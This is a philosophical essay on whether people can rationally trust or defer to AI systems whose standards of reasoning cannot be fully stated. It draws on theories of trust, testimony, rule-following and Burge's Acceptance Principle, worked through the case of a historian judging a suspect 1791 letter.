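# Whether humans can rationally trust AI systems whose reasoning standards cannot be fully stated

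## Trust, reliance and reasoning together

People reason together by comparing evidence, pointing out what an argument has missed, and sometimes changing their minds because someone whose judgement they respect sees a case differently. Many now do the same with AI systems, mostly large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Philosophers have long asked when it is rational to depend on another person's word or judgement. Nobody, including the engineers who built it, can fully state an AI system's standards of reasoning, which are the norms by which a reasoner judges what supports what, how strongly, and when to change its mind. This adds a difficulty, but it does not by itself make trust in the system irrational, because nobody can fully state a human being's standards either.

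### The letter

Suppose a historian has to decide whether a letter dated 1791 is genuine. The paper and ink suit that date, but the writer mentions crossing a bridge that opened in 1794, and the handwriting does not match the supposed author's other letters. The dealer says that the author's daughter made this copy some years later, changed "ferry" to "bridge", and kept it after a house fire destroyed the original. The historian describes all this to an AI system, which answers that the explanation is possible but "too convenient".

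She asks for the rule behind that verdict, and the system has none that works. "Distrust any story that clears up every difficulty at once" would rule out most good explanations, since they are meant to clear up difficulties. "Distrust any story in which the decisive evidence burned" would rule out some true stories, because archives do burn. The system can point out that the dealer profits from his story and that nothing outside it supports the fire, but it cannot say how much each point counts or when such points together justify distrust. The historian, who has had the same feeling about other documents, cannot say either. Several philosophers have argued that standards like these are not fully statable, meaning that no finite list of explicit rules captures them for every case. This is a stronger claim than that nobody has yet written the list.

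She might use the system's help in three ways. She might accept a fact on its word, such as that the bridge opened in 1794. If that is wrong, a county archive will show it. She might follow its argument that nobody in 1791 could have crossed a bridge that opened in 1794, so either the date or the wording is not original. Here she hardly needs to trust the system, because she can check the steps herself, and they would be just as good from any other source. Or she might let its judgement change her own, for instance by lowering the probability she gives to the daughter's copy from about 70% to 40% after the system calls it "too convenient".

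Letting the system's judgement change her own requires the most trust. She can't look up in an archive how convenient a letter has to be before it becomes suspicious, and there are no steps for her to check. She has only the verdict and whatever reasons she has to think the system judges such things well, and this case may be unlike anything in its training. A wrong date for a bridge spoils one catalogue entry, but if she picks up a habit of suspicion from a system that judges poorly, she may apply it to later documents too.

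In *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, the philosopher Richard Foley (2001) separated two worries that a hearer may have. The first is whether the speaker is sincere. The second is how far, if at all, the speaker's opinion should affect the hearer's own, and it remains even when the hearer is sure of the speaker's sincerity. Foley thought this second worry was closely connected to self-trust, and the letter shows why. The historian used her own standards to reach 70%, so she has to decide how much to trust those standards before she can decide how far to revise that figure.

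The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute among philosophers over how to treat the word of even acknowledged experts. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces whatever reasons I already had on the question. Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy answer that it is a very strong reason that I should add to my others. Lackey objects that replacement could justify someone in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who tells him that women are inferior to men. Adding also better describes the historian, who still weighs her own reasons when she moves from 70% to 40%. If she dropped them, she would be deferring to the system and no longer reasoning with it.

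### Reliance and trust

Most recent philosophy of trust starts from the contrast between trust and mere reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours, as the story goes, set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any regard he had for them. On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on that person's good will. The truster accepts being vulnerable to ill will or indifference without expecting either, and when things go wrong she can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Baier also described shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, as they may have no choice. They still rely on the shop, perhaps on its new guards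 and its owner's wish for profits, but they no longer trust it.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers have mostly kept the word "betrayed" and dropped "let down". The milder term is worth keeping. A colleague who gives the historian a careless opinion on the letter has let her down, but "betrayed" would be too strong.

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance has held up better than her appeal to good will. Carolyn McLeod's *Trust* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objections that we seem to trust strangers without any view about their good will towards us, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trust concerns commitments. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague always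 brings too much lunch and I eat what is left. I rely on the leftovers, but I have no complaint on a day when there are none unless we had planned to eat together.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on trust and knowledge, Dormandy (2020) explains the general point by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A woman may expect *that* her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does when she works late, without expecting it *of* him, since it is her turn. On another night, when it is his turn, she may expect it of him but doubt that he will remember. Reliance needs only a working assumption about what will happen, while trust also involves something the other person owes.

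To rely on something is to act or form beliefs on the expectation that it will perform, as we do with a thermometer. Interpersonal trust is reliance on someone we take to be answerable to us, whose failure would be a betrayal and not just a malfunction. Some social scientists use "trust" for any confident prediction about another person's behaviour, which removes this distinction between trust and reliance.

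The historian relies on the AI system for the year of the bridge, and if it is wrong she will be annoyed, much as she would be with a misprint in an almanac. The comparison with instruments gets weaker when she lets the system's judgement change hers. She can test a thermometer in ice water and in steam, but she has no comparable test for a judgement such as "too convenient". The system also has something like the discretion that Baier found in trust, where the person trusted has to work out what looking after a thing involves (a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if he meant well). It selects which of the letter's oddities to raise. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves open whether a machine could ever be an agent. "Confidence" is a useful word here because it covers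 both trust and reliance.

### Testimony and conversation

Philosophers use "testimony" much more broadly than courts do. Elizabeth Fricker (2004) explains in *Testimony* that they use it for gaining beliefs by understanding and believing what others report in speech or writing. A friend's news and a newspaper report both count as testimony when you take being told something as a reason to believe it.

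Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. C. A. J. Coady required that the statement be evidence for what it states, that the speaker be competent to make it, and that it bear on an open question for people who need evidence. Critics replied that an incompetent speaker who says people burst into flames all the time still testifies, though badly. Lackey distinguished two kinds of testimony. In speaker testimony, someone reasonably intends to convey information by an act of communication. In hearer testimony, the audience reasonably takes the act to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. The distinction matters for AI because a reader may reasonably take output such as "the bridge opened in 1794" as information while doubting that the system intends anything. Philosophers also dispute whether AI output counts as an act of communication or as an assertion.

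The historian and the system are doing more than passing facts across, though. H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described talk as a cooperative activity. Participants share some purpose, even a vague one, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle, and he sorted the more specific expectations, his maxims, under four headings with an everyday parallel for each:

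- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. If I need four screws to mend a car, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe false, or what you lack adequate evidence for. If the cake needs sugar, I do not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. While I am mixing the ingredients I do not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.
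- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. I expect you to show me what you are contributing and to get on with it.

Much of what people communicate depends on these expectations. In Grice's example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B says that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". A infers that B is hinting at something like dishonesty, though B hasn't said so, because otherwise the remark would have no point. The historian reads the system in the same way. If it replied only that the dealer's story "certainly covers everything", she would take this as a sign of doubt because she assumes that the system chooses its remarks for a reason.

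The maxims do not specify what counts as adequate evidence or as relevant. Grice admitted that "be relevant" hid problems he found exceedingly difficult. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) recommends the maxims as norms for designing conversational systems, but also finds that what satisfies a maxim varies with the setting. Scientists have to support their claims in a journal article, but may trade untested hunches in informal conversation. The paper notes that even within science, people balance simplicity against accuracy in different ways. Simplicity normally counts in favour of an explanation, but the simplicity of the dealer's story may count against it. Recognising this takes judgement, and a partner can follow all four maxims and still judge badly.

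### How a language model comes to answer

To make a large language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network has to predict each token from those before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. For every prediction the network assigns a probability to each token it knows, and the training program computes a penalty from the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

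penalty = −ln *p*

The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program works out which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves them all slightly, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. Good prediction takes more than grammar. A network that has to continue a report on a forged letter will do better if its weights reflect something about forgeries. Anything the network has like a rule about convenient explanations comes from a great many texts in which people doubted one another's stories, not from someone typing it in.

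After this stage, a network simply continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the first network so that its answers score higher. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct results directly. Probably no program could check a judgment such as "too convenient".

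Many models now write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the working can affect the answer and often improves it. The historian might read the working as she would a colleague's notes. But the model generates it token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the working is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer.

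She might hope to look inside the model instead. For some models, anyone can download the weights, and every step from her question to the reply is arithmetic that a person could redo by hand with enough time. Redoing it would show completely how the model produced the words "too convenient", but it would not give her a reason to believe them. No single weight stands for suspicion about burned originals. If the network represents that suspicion at all, it does so across many weights that each have other roles too. A complete chart of the historian's neurons would likewise not give her colleagues a reason to believe her. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by looking for patterns in its internal activity that a person can understand.

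### What would make confidence rational

Grice asked why we assume that other speakers will cooperate. One answer, which he called dull, was that people do in fact cooperate, having learned to as children. He also wanted to show that the practice is reasonable and that we should not abandon it. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the understanding between two people who have started mending a car together, but quarrels and letter writing did not fit this model. He then suggested that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has an interest in exchanges that are worthwhile only if people broadly follow his conversational maxims. He was not sure he could establish even this.

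The historian faces the same gap. She can see from her colleagues' use of the system that confidence in it is common. That confidence may also be useful, since she gets through more letters in a week. McLeod's entry distinguishes trust that is rational because of the ends it serves from trust that is rational because the evidence supports it. A patient may do well to trust the emergency doctors because it keeps him calm, but his calm is not evidence that they are competent. Pamela Hieronymi argues that such benefits cannot support a belief in someone's trustworthiness, because they have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

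Past agreement is better evidence than calm, but it is also incomplete. Suppose the historian and the system have reached the same verdict on fifty ordinary letters. They share standards only if they would also agree on unfamiliar cases, and the daughter's copy may be the first of its kind that either has seen. The question is therefore what would entitle the historian to expect the system to weigh the evidence well in a case like this one, regardless of whether other people expect it to or how convenient it would be if it did. Such an entitlement could make it rational for her to let the system's judgement change her own.

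## Why standards of reasoning cannot be fully stated

Neither the historian nor the AI system could give a rule for when a story is "too convenient". Philosophers have offered several reasons to doubt that even a more patient person could write one down. Their arguments have different conclusions, and some would hold even if we had a complete list of rules.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), tells of a Tortoise who challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept a conclusion from Euclid. The Tortoise grants the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z:

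(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles replies that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise has him write that down as a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then accepts C but still not Z, because a reader could grant A, B and C and fail to see that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he has to add E. Some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and says there are several million to come.

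Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise. Calling C a rule instead would not fix the mistake. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) imagines the Tortoise accepting the rule "From A and B infer Z" and still declining to infer Z. The Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and Achilles cannot supply that readiness by writing down another premise or rule.

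Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the story to show that no list of written rules captures everything involved in doing what people do. The story supports a weaker claim, that a list of rules does not apply itself, so whoever uses it must already be able to do something that is not on the list. The list could still contain every rule, as it could for a short computer program that adds Z to its memory whenever the memory contains A and B. Carroll's story does not rule out that someone could write down every rule the historian reasons by, and that a trained colleague could then use the list.

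### Plus and quus

Even a rule that anyone can state raises the problem of what following it consists of. Saul Kripke developed this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) from an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the argument in detail.

Imagine a woman who has done a great many additions, all with numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he claims that she has never meant addition by "plus". She has meant another function, quus:

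x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers cannot show whether she meant plus or quus. She has said that 12 + 10 is 22 and that 56 + 56 is 112, and someone who meant quus would have said the same. The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks her to name that fact.

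She might say she was following a procedure of counting out 68 marbles, then 57, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she has always meant "quount", which matches counting on every heap she has met so far. He can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way, so she faces a regress much like the one the Tortoise sets up.

She might instead appeal to her dispositions, meaning what she would have answered had anyone asked. The sceptic has three objections to this:

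- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so her dispositions also fit a function that equals addition for the numbers she can manage and gives 5 beyond them.
- She may be disposed to make regular mistakes, such as saying that 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11. If her dispositions fix what she means, these would not be mistakes.
- A disposition only describes what she will say, while the meaning of "plus" should settle what she ought to say.

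Kripke's solution, which he called sceptical, gives up the search for such a fact. Instead, we may say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Philosophers still dispute whether he had to give up the search. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, introduces essays in which Henry Jackman defends the appeal to dispositions and James Shaw argues that people mean addition because it is the most regular way to continue their past answers. Verheggen considers the issues as unresolved as when Kripke raised them.

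One part of the argument survives whatever we decide about meaning. Any finite run of cases fits many rules that disagree about the next one. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a schoolroom version. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, and with 10 if we add 2 and 4 by turns. It continues with 7004 if the *n*th number comes from this formula:

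f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

The historian is in the same position with her fifty letters. The system's verdicts on them fit the rule "weigh the evidence as a good historian would", but they also fit "weigh the evidence as a good historian would, unless the document is a relative's copy, and then call it suspicious". A colleague's verdicts on the same letters would fit both rules too. Researchers can test models for quus-like divergences, but any set of tests is also finite.

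Kripke's argument shows that neither a stated rule nor a record of past answers determines, by itself, how someone should answer in a new case. It does not show that any standard is impossible to state, because its example is addition, which is easy to state, unlike "too convenient".

### Judgement without a code

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argued that ethical standards cannot be completely listed. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but must also be able to tell when respecting someone's right matters more, even though it will upset somebody else. McDowell agreed with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought that however subtle a code was, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically struck its author as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.

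McDowell blamed resistance to this idea on the prejudice that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula. Wittgenstein had imagined a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, does so correctly up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. McDowell accepted our confidence that ordinary pupils will not do this, but he thought it rests on shared ways of responding, not on our having detected a mental mechanism that guarantees the right answers. Everything we have seen a pupil do is compatible with a later divergence. If shared ways of responding are a good enough basis for confidence in arithmetic, where we do have a formula, then the lack of a formula for kindness is no reason to call kind people inconsistent.

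McDowell also described disagreements over hard cases in which the arguments run out and one person says, "But don't you see?" He thought a skilful description of the case could still bring the other person to see it differently, and that this was an appeal to reason even though it does not compel assent as a proof does. He therefore rejected both conclusions open to a believer in codes, that a hidden formula would settle the question or that there is nothing to get right. Much of the conversation about the letter relies on such descriptions. Once the system has mentioned the dealer's profit and the undocumented fire, the historian may come to share its suspicion, though nothing forces her to.

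McDowell thought it plain to "an unprejudiced eye" that judgement is uncodifiable, but he did not prove it. A defender of rules could reply that a rule may hold in every case without deciding every case. For example, a burned original always counts against a story, but other considerations sometimes outweigh it. The defender would then have to explain how much each consideration counts. If a letter has only thirty features that may be present or absent, they can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion, and the historian would need to say how much each combination counts. A compact formula might cover them all. McDowell gives us good reason to stop assuming that one must exist, but he does not show that none does. We also have to extend his argument from kindness to evidence, though a historian's sense of what matters in a letter seems close to a kind person's sense of what matters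 in a situation.

Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge is that we know more than we can tell. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, illustrates it with two programmers who use the same language model. The experienced one ends up with sound code, while the novice gets code that looks right but fails under inspection. The experienced programmer may not be able to say everything she was looking for. But tacit knowledge can still be statable, even if the person who has it cannot state it. A cyclist usually cannot explain how she keeps her balance, but an engineer can write equations for it.

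Harman argued that even a full statement of logic would not be a theory of reasoning, because reasoning means changing one's beliefs and the principles of logic do not mention belief. According to modus ponens, *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". But someone who believes both premises and finds *q* absurd may do better to give up *p* than to believe *q*.

The historian has this problem with the letter. Its date, its original wording and the county's record of when the bridge opened are logically inconsistent. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three, and logic does not determine which. The dealer wants her to give up the wording.

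Harman thought that even "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. A person who notices a contradiction among her beliefs but has no time to find its source should sometimes live with it. Any sensible person also believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, so they cannot all be true. Harman thought we revise our views by changing as little as we can while making the whole more coherent, and these two aims can conflict. He did not think probability theory could replace such judgement in general, since the calculations may grow exponentially and finite creatures can manage them only in special cases.

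Not all reasoning changes beliefs, as when we work out what follows from an assumption we do not hold. But the historian wants the system's help with reasoning that does, such as lowering a probability from 70% to 40%.

### People and networks

People's standards of reasoning may be not yet stated, too complex to state usefully, or impossible to state even in principle. Each description fits some part of how the historian reasons. She could easily write down some of her standards, such as checking when bridges opened. A complete account of her neurons might predict all her verdicts, but nobody has such an account and nobody could follow it. If McDowell's argument extends to evidence, no finite list of standards would capture what makes her judgement good.

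Engineers have a complete account of a neural network in its weights and the program that runs them, which form a finite set of explicit instructions. Together with the random numbers the program draws when it picks each token, these instructions determine every answer the system would give. So engineers might seem to have already stated the network's standards of reasoning.

However, that account covers the network's mistakes as well as its good judgments. Kripke's sceptic objected that dispositions determine what someone will say, not what she ought to say, and the same objection applies to the weights. To extract standards from them, an engineer would have to separate the cases in which the network judges a story well from those in which it errs, and she would already need standards to do that. The network's whole behaviour can be stated, but the statement would be too long to be useful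 to the historian. Researchers may yet state some of its regularities more briefly, though they dispute whether inspecting the mechanism could settle which rule a network follows. McDowell's argument about what makes a verdict on the letter a good one applies equally whether a person or a network gives the verdict.

### Two formal results

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explanation as a search. The explainer has a network of *N_R* concepts, with links between those that cohere, and the listener shares *N_K* of them. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a shared one and lead the listener from it to the new one, trying one concept at each step. The main analysis makes several assumptions:

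- Every concept in the explainer's network links to every other.
- Both parties are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly.
- The explainer can put every concept into words.
- The listener accepts any chain of links, however long.

The expected number of steps is then:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

If the explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares 10 of them, an explanation takes about 27 steps on average, compared with 150 if the listener shares only one.

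Each attempt to explain takes effort, and neither party knows how many concepts they share. If they initially consider every amount of overlap equally likely, the chance that the next attempt will succeed starts at one half and falls to about a third after one failure. Once the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, it is rational to stop, even if they share a concept that would have worked. The listener must then do without an explanation, and Truong and colleagues conclude that people may have to accept what AI systems tell them on trust.

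The model excludes unstatable standards by assumption, so it cannot show that they make trust necessary. It does show that people can run out of time to explain things that can be stated. Truong and colleagues think conversation with AI comes close to their ideal conditions, partly because machines "can articulate tacit knowledge", but the exchange over "too convenient" suggests otherwise.

The model makes explanation look harder than it is in ordinary conversation, because the explainer tries concepts blindly. A real listener can say "I know about copyists but not about dealers" and save much of the search. The model also leaves out a difficulty, because a link records only that two ideas fit together. The historian could follow every link and still not know whether 40% was the right figure. If explanation fails, she could still suspend judgement instead of trusting.

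Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

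The simplest version of the proof concerns a system *A* that always finishes and gives the same answer each time. We write a program *G* that asks *A* whether *G* itself will eventually stop. *G* then runs forever if *A* answers yes, and stops at once if *A* answers anything else or declines to answer. A yes would therefore be false, so an accurate *A* does not give it, and *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can prove that *G* stops, but *A* can never give the correct answer. Building a better system does not help, because we can write a new *G* for it.

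Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibrated systems, whose probability of answering "halts" need only be within 0.25 of the true probability. Some program then provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always declines to answer.

The theorem has little to do with ordinary conversation because its definitions are so strict. The historian does not assume her colleagues never make mistakes, and she can sensibly revise her opinion on the word of someone who is sometimes wrong. The human's advantage in the proof also comes entirely from assuming that *A* is accurate. If *A* makes mistakes, the human's proof fails.

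A similar trick works on people. Suppose someone asks the historian, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer, "yes" or "no", would be false, so if she never errs she must stay silent. A bystander who assumes that she never errs can then correctly say that she will not answer "no". This is no reason to doubt her about letters. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case and accept that a system could still solve a vast number of other problems. Their proof also requires *A* to be a fully specified program, so it does not support the idea that unstatable standards are the obstacle to trust.

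### The parity argument

Nobody can fully state a colleague's standards of reasoning, but it is still sometimes rational to let a colleague's judgement change one's own. So being unable to fully state a reasoner's standards does not by itself make it irrational to have confidence in that reasoner, whether it is a person or an AI system.

I think this parity argument succeeds. To reject it, the historian would have to stop learning from her colleagues' judgement, and she might have to stop relying on her own, since she cannot state her standards either. But the argument only removes one objection to confidence in AI systems. It doesn't provide a reason for that confidence, because some people who cannot state their standards have poor judgement. A man who judges letters according to his mood is one example, and nobody should listen to him.

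The best reply is that people can do without a full statement of their standards because they share a biology, much of an upbringing and a practice of correcting one another. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that nothing ensures that we will all extend a word to new situations in the same way. He thought we mostly do because we share "routes of interest and feeling, modes of response, senses of humour and of significance". McDowell used this shared background to explain how a pupil can see a few examples and go on correctly to new ones. She does not have to guess a formula, because she already tends to see the same similarities as her teacher.

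If this is right, the historian can learn more from a colleague's fifty verdicts than from the same fifty verdicts given by the system, because she has a reason beyond the verdicts to expect her colleague to judge further cases as she would.

Training on human text may supply some of this background. It gives a network an enormous written record of what people have found suspicious, similar or beside the point, though it doesn't give it human biology. The network is in a way the reverse of McDowell's pupil, who gets very little instruction but shares her teacher's nature. More examples rule out more quus-like alternatives, but never all of them. The network's design and training also favour some ways of continuing from these examples over others, as human nature does, but we cannot assume that the two favour the same ones.

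Fenoglio argues that training cannot supply the practice of mutual correction. On this account, conversation between a person and a language model is a new kind of language game, Wittgenstein's term for a shared activity in which words have their use. In this game, people bear all the responsibility for the norms. Only they enforce standards of correctness and are accountable for what follows, and the model's output counts for something only when a person takes it up.

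Fenoglio draws here on Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. On this view, whether a model is a participant depends on whether others can hold it to what it says and make it bear the consequences. More capable models would therefore not change the situation, and no behaviour could show that a model had become a participant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

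This is a serious objection to interpersonal trust in language models, because such trust requires someone who is answerable. It does much less to show that a model's standards will diverge from ours. If no behaviour could count as evidence of participation, a lack of participation does not predict any particular behaviour. Correction in only one direction can also produce agreement, as when a tuner corrects a piano. Kripke's sceptical solution requires only that someone's answers agree with ours often enough, and a network could presumably meet that condition for addition.

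Nor does a shared background guarantee that people will agree or be right. McDowell's hard cases arise among people who share one, and two historians with the same teacher may miss the same forgery. A shared background gives us evidence, which may be strong or weak, that others will go on as we do. The system's training on human text gives the historian some of this evidence, but it is weakest for cases unlike anything people have written about, and the daughter's copy may be one of them. To let the system's judgement change her own in such a case, she needs either better evidence about the system itself or an argument that she may accept a speaker's word without such evidence.

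## Arguments for trusting a speaker by default

Suppose a stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, and her listener has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses a similar conversation to introduce a dispute that goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume's side holds that the listener should suspend belief until he has some reason to think the stranger is sincere and competent, while Reid's side holds that he may believe her straight away unless he has a reason not to. If Reid is right and his view extends to AI systems, the historian could accept her system's statements before she knows how often they are right.

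### Hume and Reid

In the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume treated a report much like any other sign. People learn from experience that smoke goes with fire, and they learn in the same way that events usually happened as witnesses describe them. Experience also teaches them to discount some witnesses, such as a delirious man or a known liar.

Reid replied in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that belief in other people's word does not come from experience. Small children believe nearly everything they are told, and experience makes them more cautious. If the belief came from experience, they would start with little of it and gain more as they checked more reports. Reid concluded that people have two matching natural dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others say. He thought the first was strong even in liars, who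 say a hundred true things for every lie.

A disposition can be natural without being rational, so the point about children does not show that trusting by default is rational. But Hume's view also has a difficulty, because hardly anyone has checked enough reports to show that reports are usually true. Most of the evidence the historian could give that atlases are reliable comes from other people. A follower of Hume can answer that the historian has been checking small reports, such as whether a shop is open, since she was a child.

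Reid attributes to human nature both a disposition to believe others and a disposition to tell the truth. A reader may be as ready to believe a language model's fluent prose as she is to believe a neighbour, but any tendency the model has to produce true statements comes from its training rather than from human nature. Hume's demand for evidence that a speaker is reliable, however, is easier to meet for a model than for a stranger, because anyone can ask the model a thousand questions with known answers.

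### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge gave Reid's side an influential modern argument in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his Acceptance Principle, if someone presents a statement as true and you understand it, you have a right to accept it unless you have stronger reasons not to. This default entitlement does not depend on first having evidence about the source. Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers of the same name, stresses that hearers believe what they hear without using the principle as a premise. Philosophers state it afterwards to describe a right the hearers already had. On Burge's account, a four-year-old can know that whales are mammals because her father told her, even though she cannot give any reasons for thinking him reliable.

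Burge's argument for the principle, as Graham sets it out, has two premises:

- **From intelligibility to rationality:** an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing statements with content takes a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons.
- **From rationality to truth:** a rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being has perception, memory and reason, which normally give it true beliefs and help it correct its mistakes.

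An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth. Both signs can sometimes mislead. The argument has no premise about human beings, and Graham remarks that the source could equally be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

The obvious problem is lying, since a rational being may have many true beliefs and still have good reasons not to share them. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why Burge thought otherwise. Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. Someone who lies for profit may be acting rationally for his own ends, but he sets that use of reason against its function of presenting the truth. If nothing suggests that a speaker has a personal interest in lying, the hearer may presume that she is sincere.

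Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, because a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector, for example, may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive. People learned much of what they tell one another by perception, and Burge himself later held that perception need not be reliable even in normal conditions. Graham also argues that reason's function of serving truth impersonally does not imply a function of passing the truth on to others.

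Burge once held that a hearer could gain purely a priori knowledge from testimony, meaning knowledge whose justification does not depend on the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to regard this as a large mistake, because the hearer has to perceive the words. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, points out that Burge kept the view that default trust has a basis in reason.

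If speakers are reliable only because of contingent facts about human social life, such as the shame of being caught in a lie, default trust in people may still be legitimate. But that trust would not automatically extend to an AI system, which does not share that life.

### When the source predicts text

In 1993, readers could safely assume that almost any intelligible paragraph came from a person. Language models trained to predict text now produce such paragraphs too, and philosophers disagree about what rational source, if any, the models' paragraphs have.

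*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that LLM text, however fluent and informative, has no meaning. If so, the Acceptance Principle never applies to it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds instead that the text can have meaning, and be true or false, because of what the LLM's designers intended. Either way, the historian can read "the bridge opened in 1794" and look up the date to check it, and she needs no more meaning than that for her purpose. Some writers, as in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), deny that such text is testimony at all.

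The rational source might be the model itself. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Graham examined the philosophers Cappelen and Dever's argument that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Yunlong Cao argued against attributing mental properties to computers. He held that experts can in principle verify any program by going through its steps, so the program itself best explains what the computer produces, and a mind would add nothing to the explanation. This directly challenges Burge, who explains intelligible statements by a rational source. However, Cao's reasoning may also rule out human minds. A complete account of the historian's neurons would explain her remarks too, but nobody would conclude that she has no mind.

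Alternatively, the rational sources might be the people who wrote the training text. Edward Mark proposed at the same conference that a language model can report what some speaker would say. A user may then believe a statement if four conditions hold:

- The speaker is an authority on the subject.
- The speaker has asserted the statement somewhere.
- The model reliably reports what the speaker asserted.
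- The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter.

This suits the bridge, whose opening date some local historian presumably wrote down, but not "too convenient", because no authority has said anything about this letter. The user also needs justification for her belief about the model, so what Mark describes is not default trust.

Even if a language model is a rational source in some sense, its statements are likely to be true on that account only if its abilities have the function of producing true statements. On the account of functions that Graham favours, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why there are hearts. Burge did not reduce reason's function to such a history, but a trained network's history is the obvious place to look for its function. Training favours whatever improves the network's predictions or raises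 the scores of its answers. True statements often do this, but a mistake that every guidebook repeats may also improve predictions, and a flattering remark may raise scores. Training rewards truth more directly where a program can check the results, but this does not help with verdicts on letters.

Burge requires a way of forming beliefs to be reliable only in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions that explain how we came to form beliefs that way. On Graham's reconstruction, the normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which the human language faculty evolved and each of us learned to talk. Outside those conditions, we are still entitled to believe what we are told as long as we have no reason to think we have left them. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's message for a colleague's email therefore keeps his entitlement to believe it, even if the chatbot is usually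 wrong.

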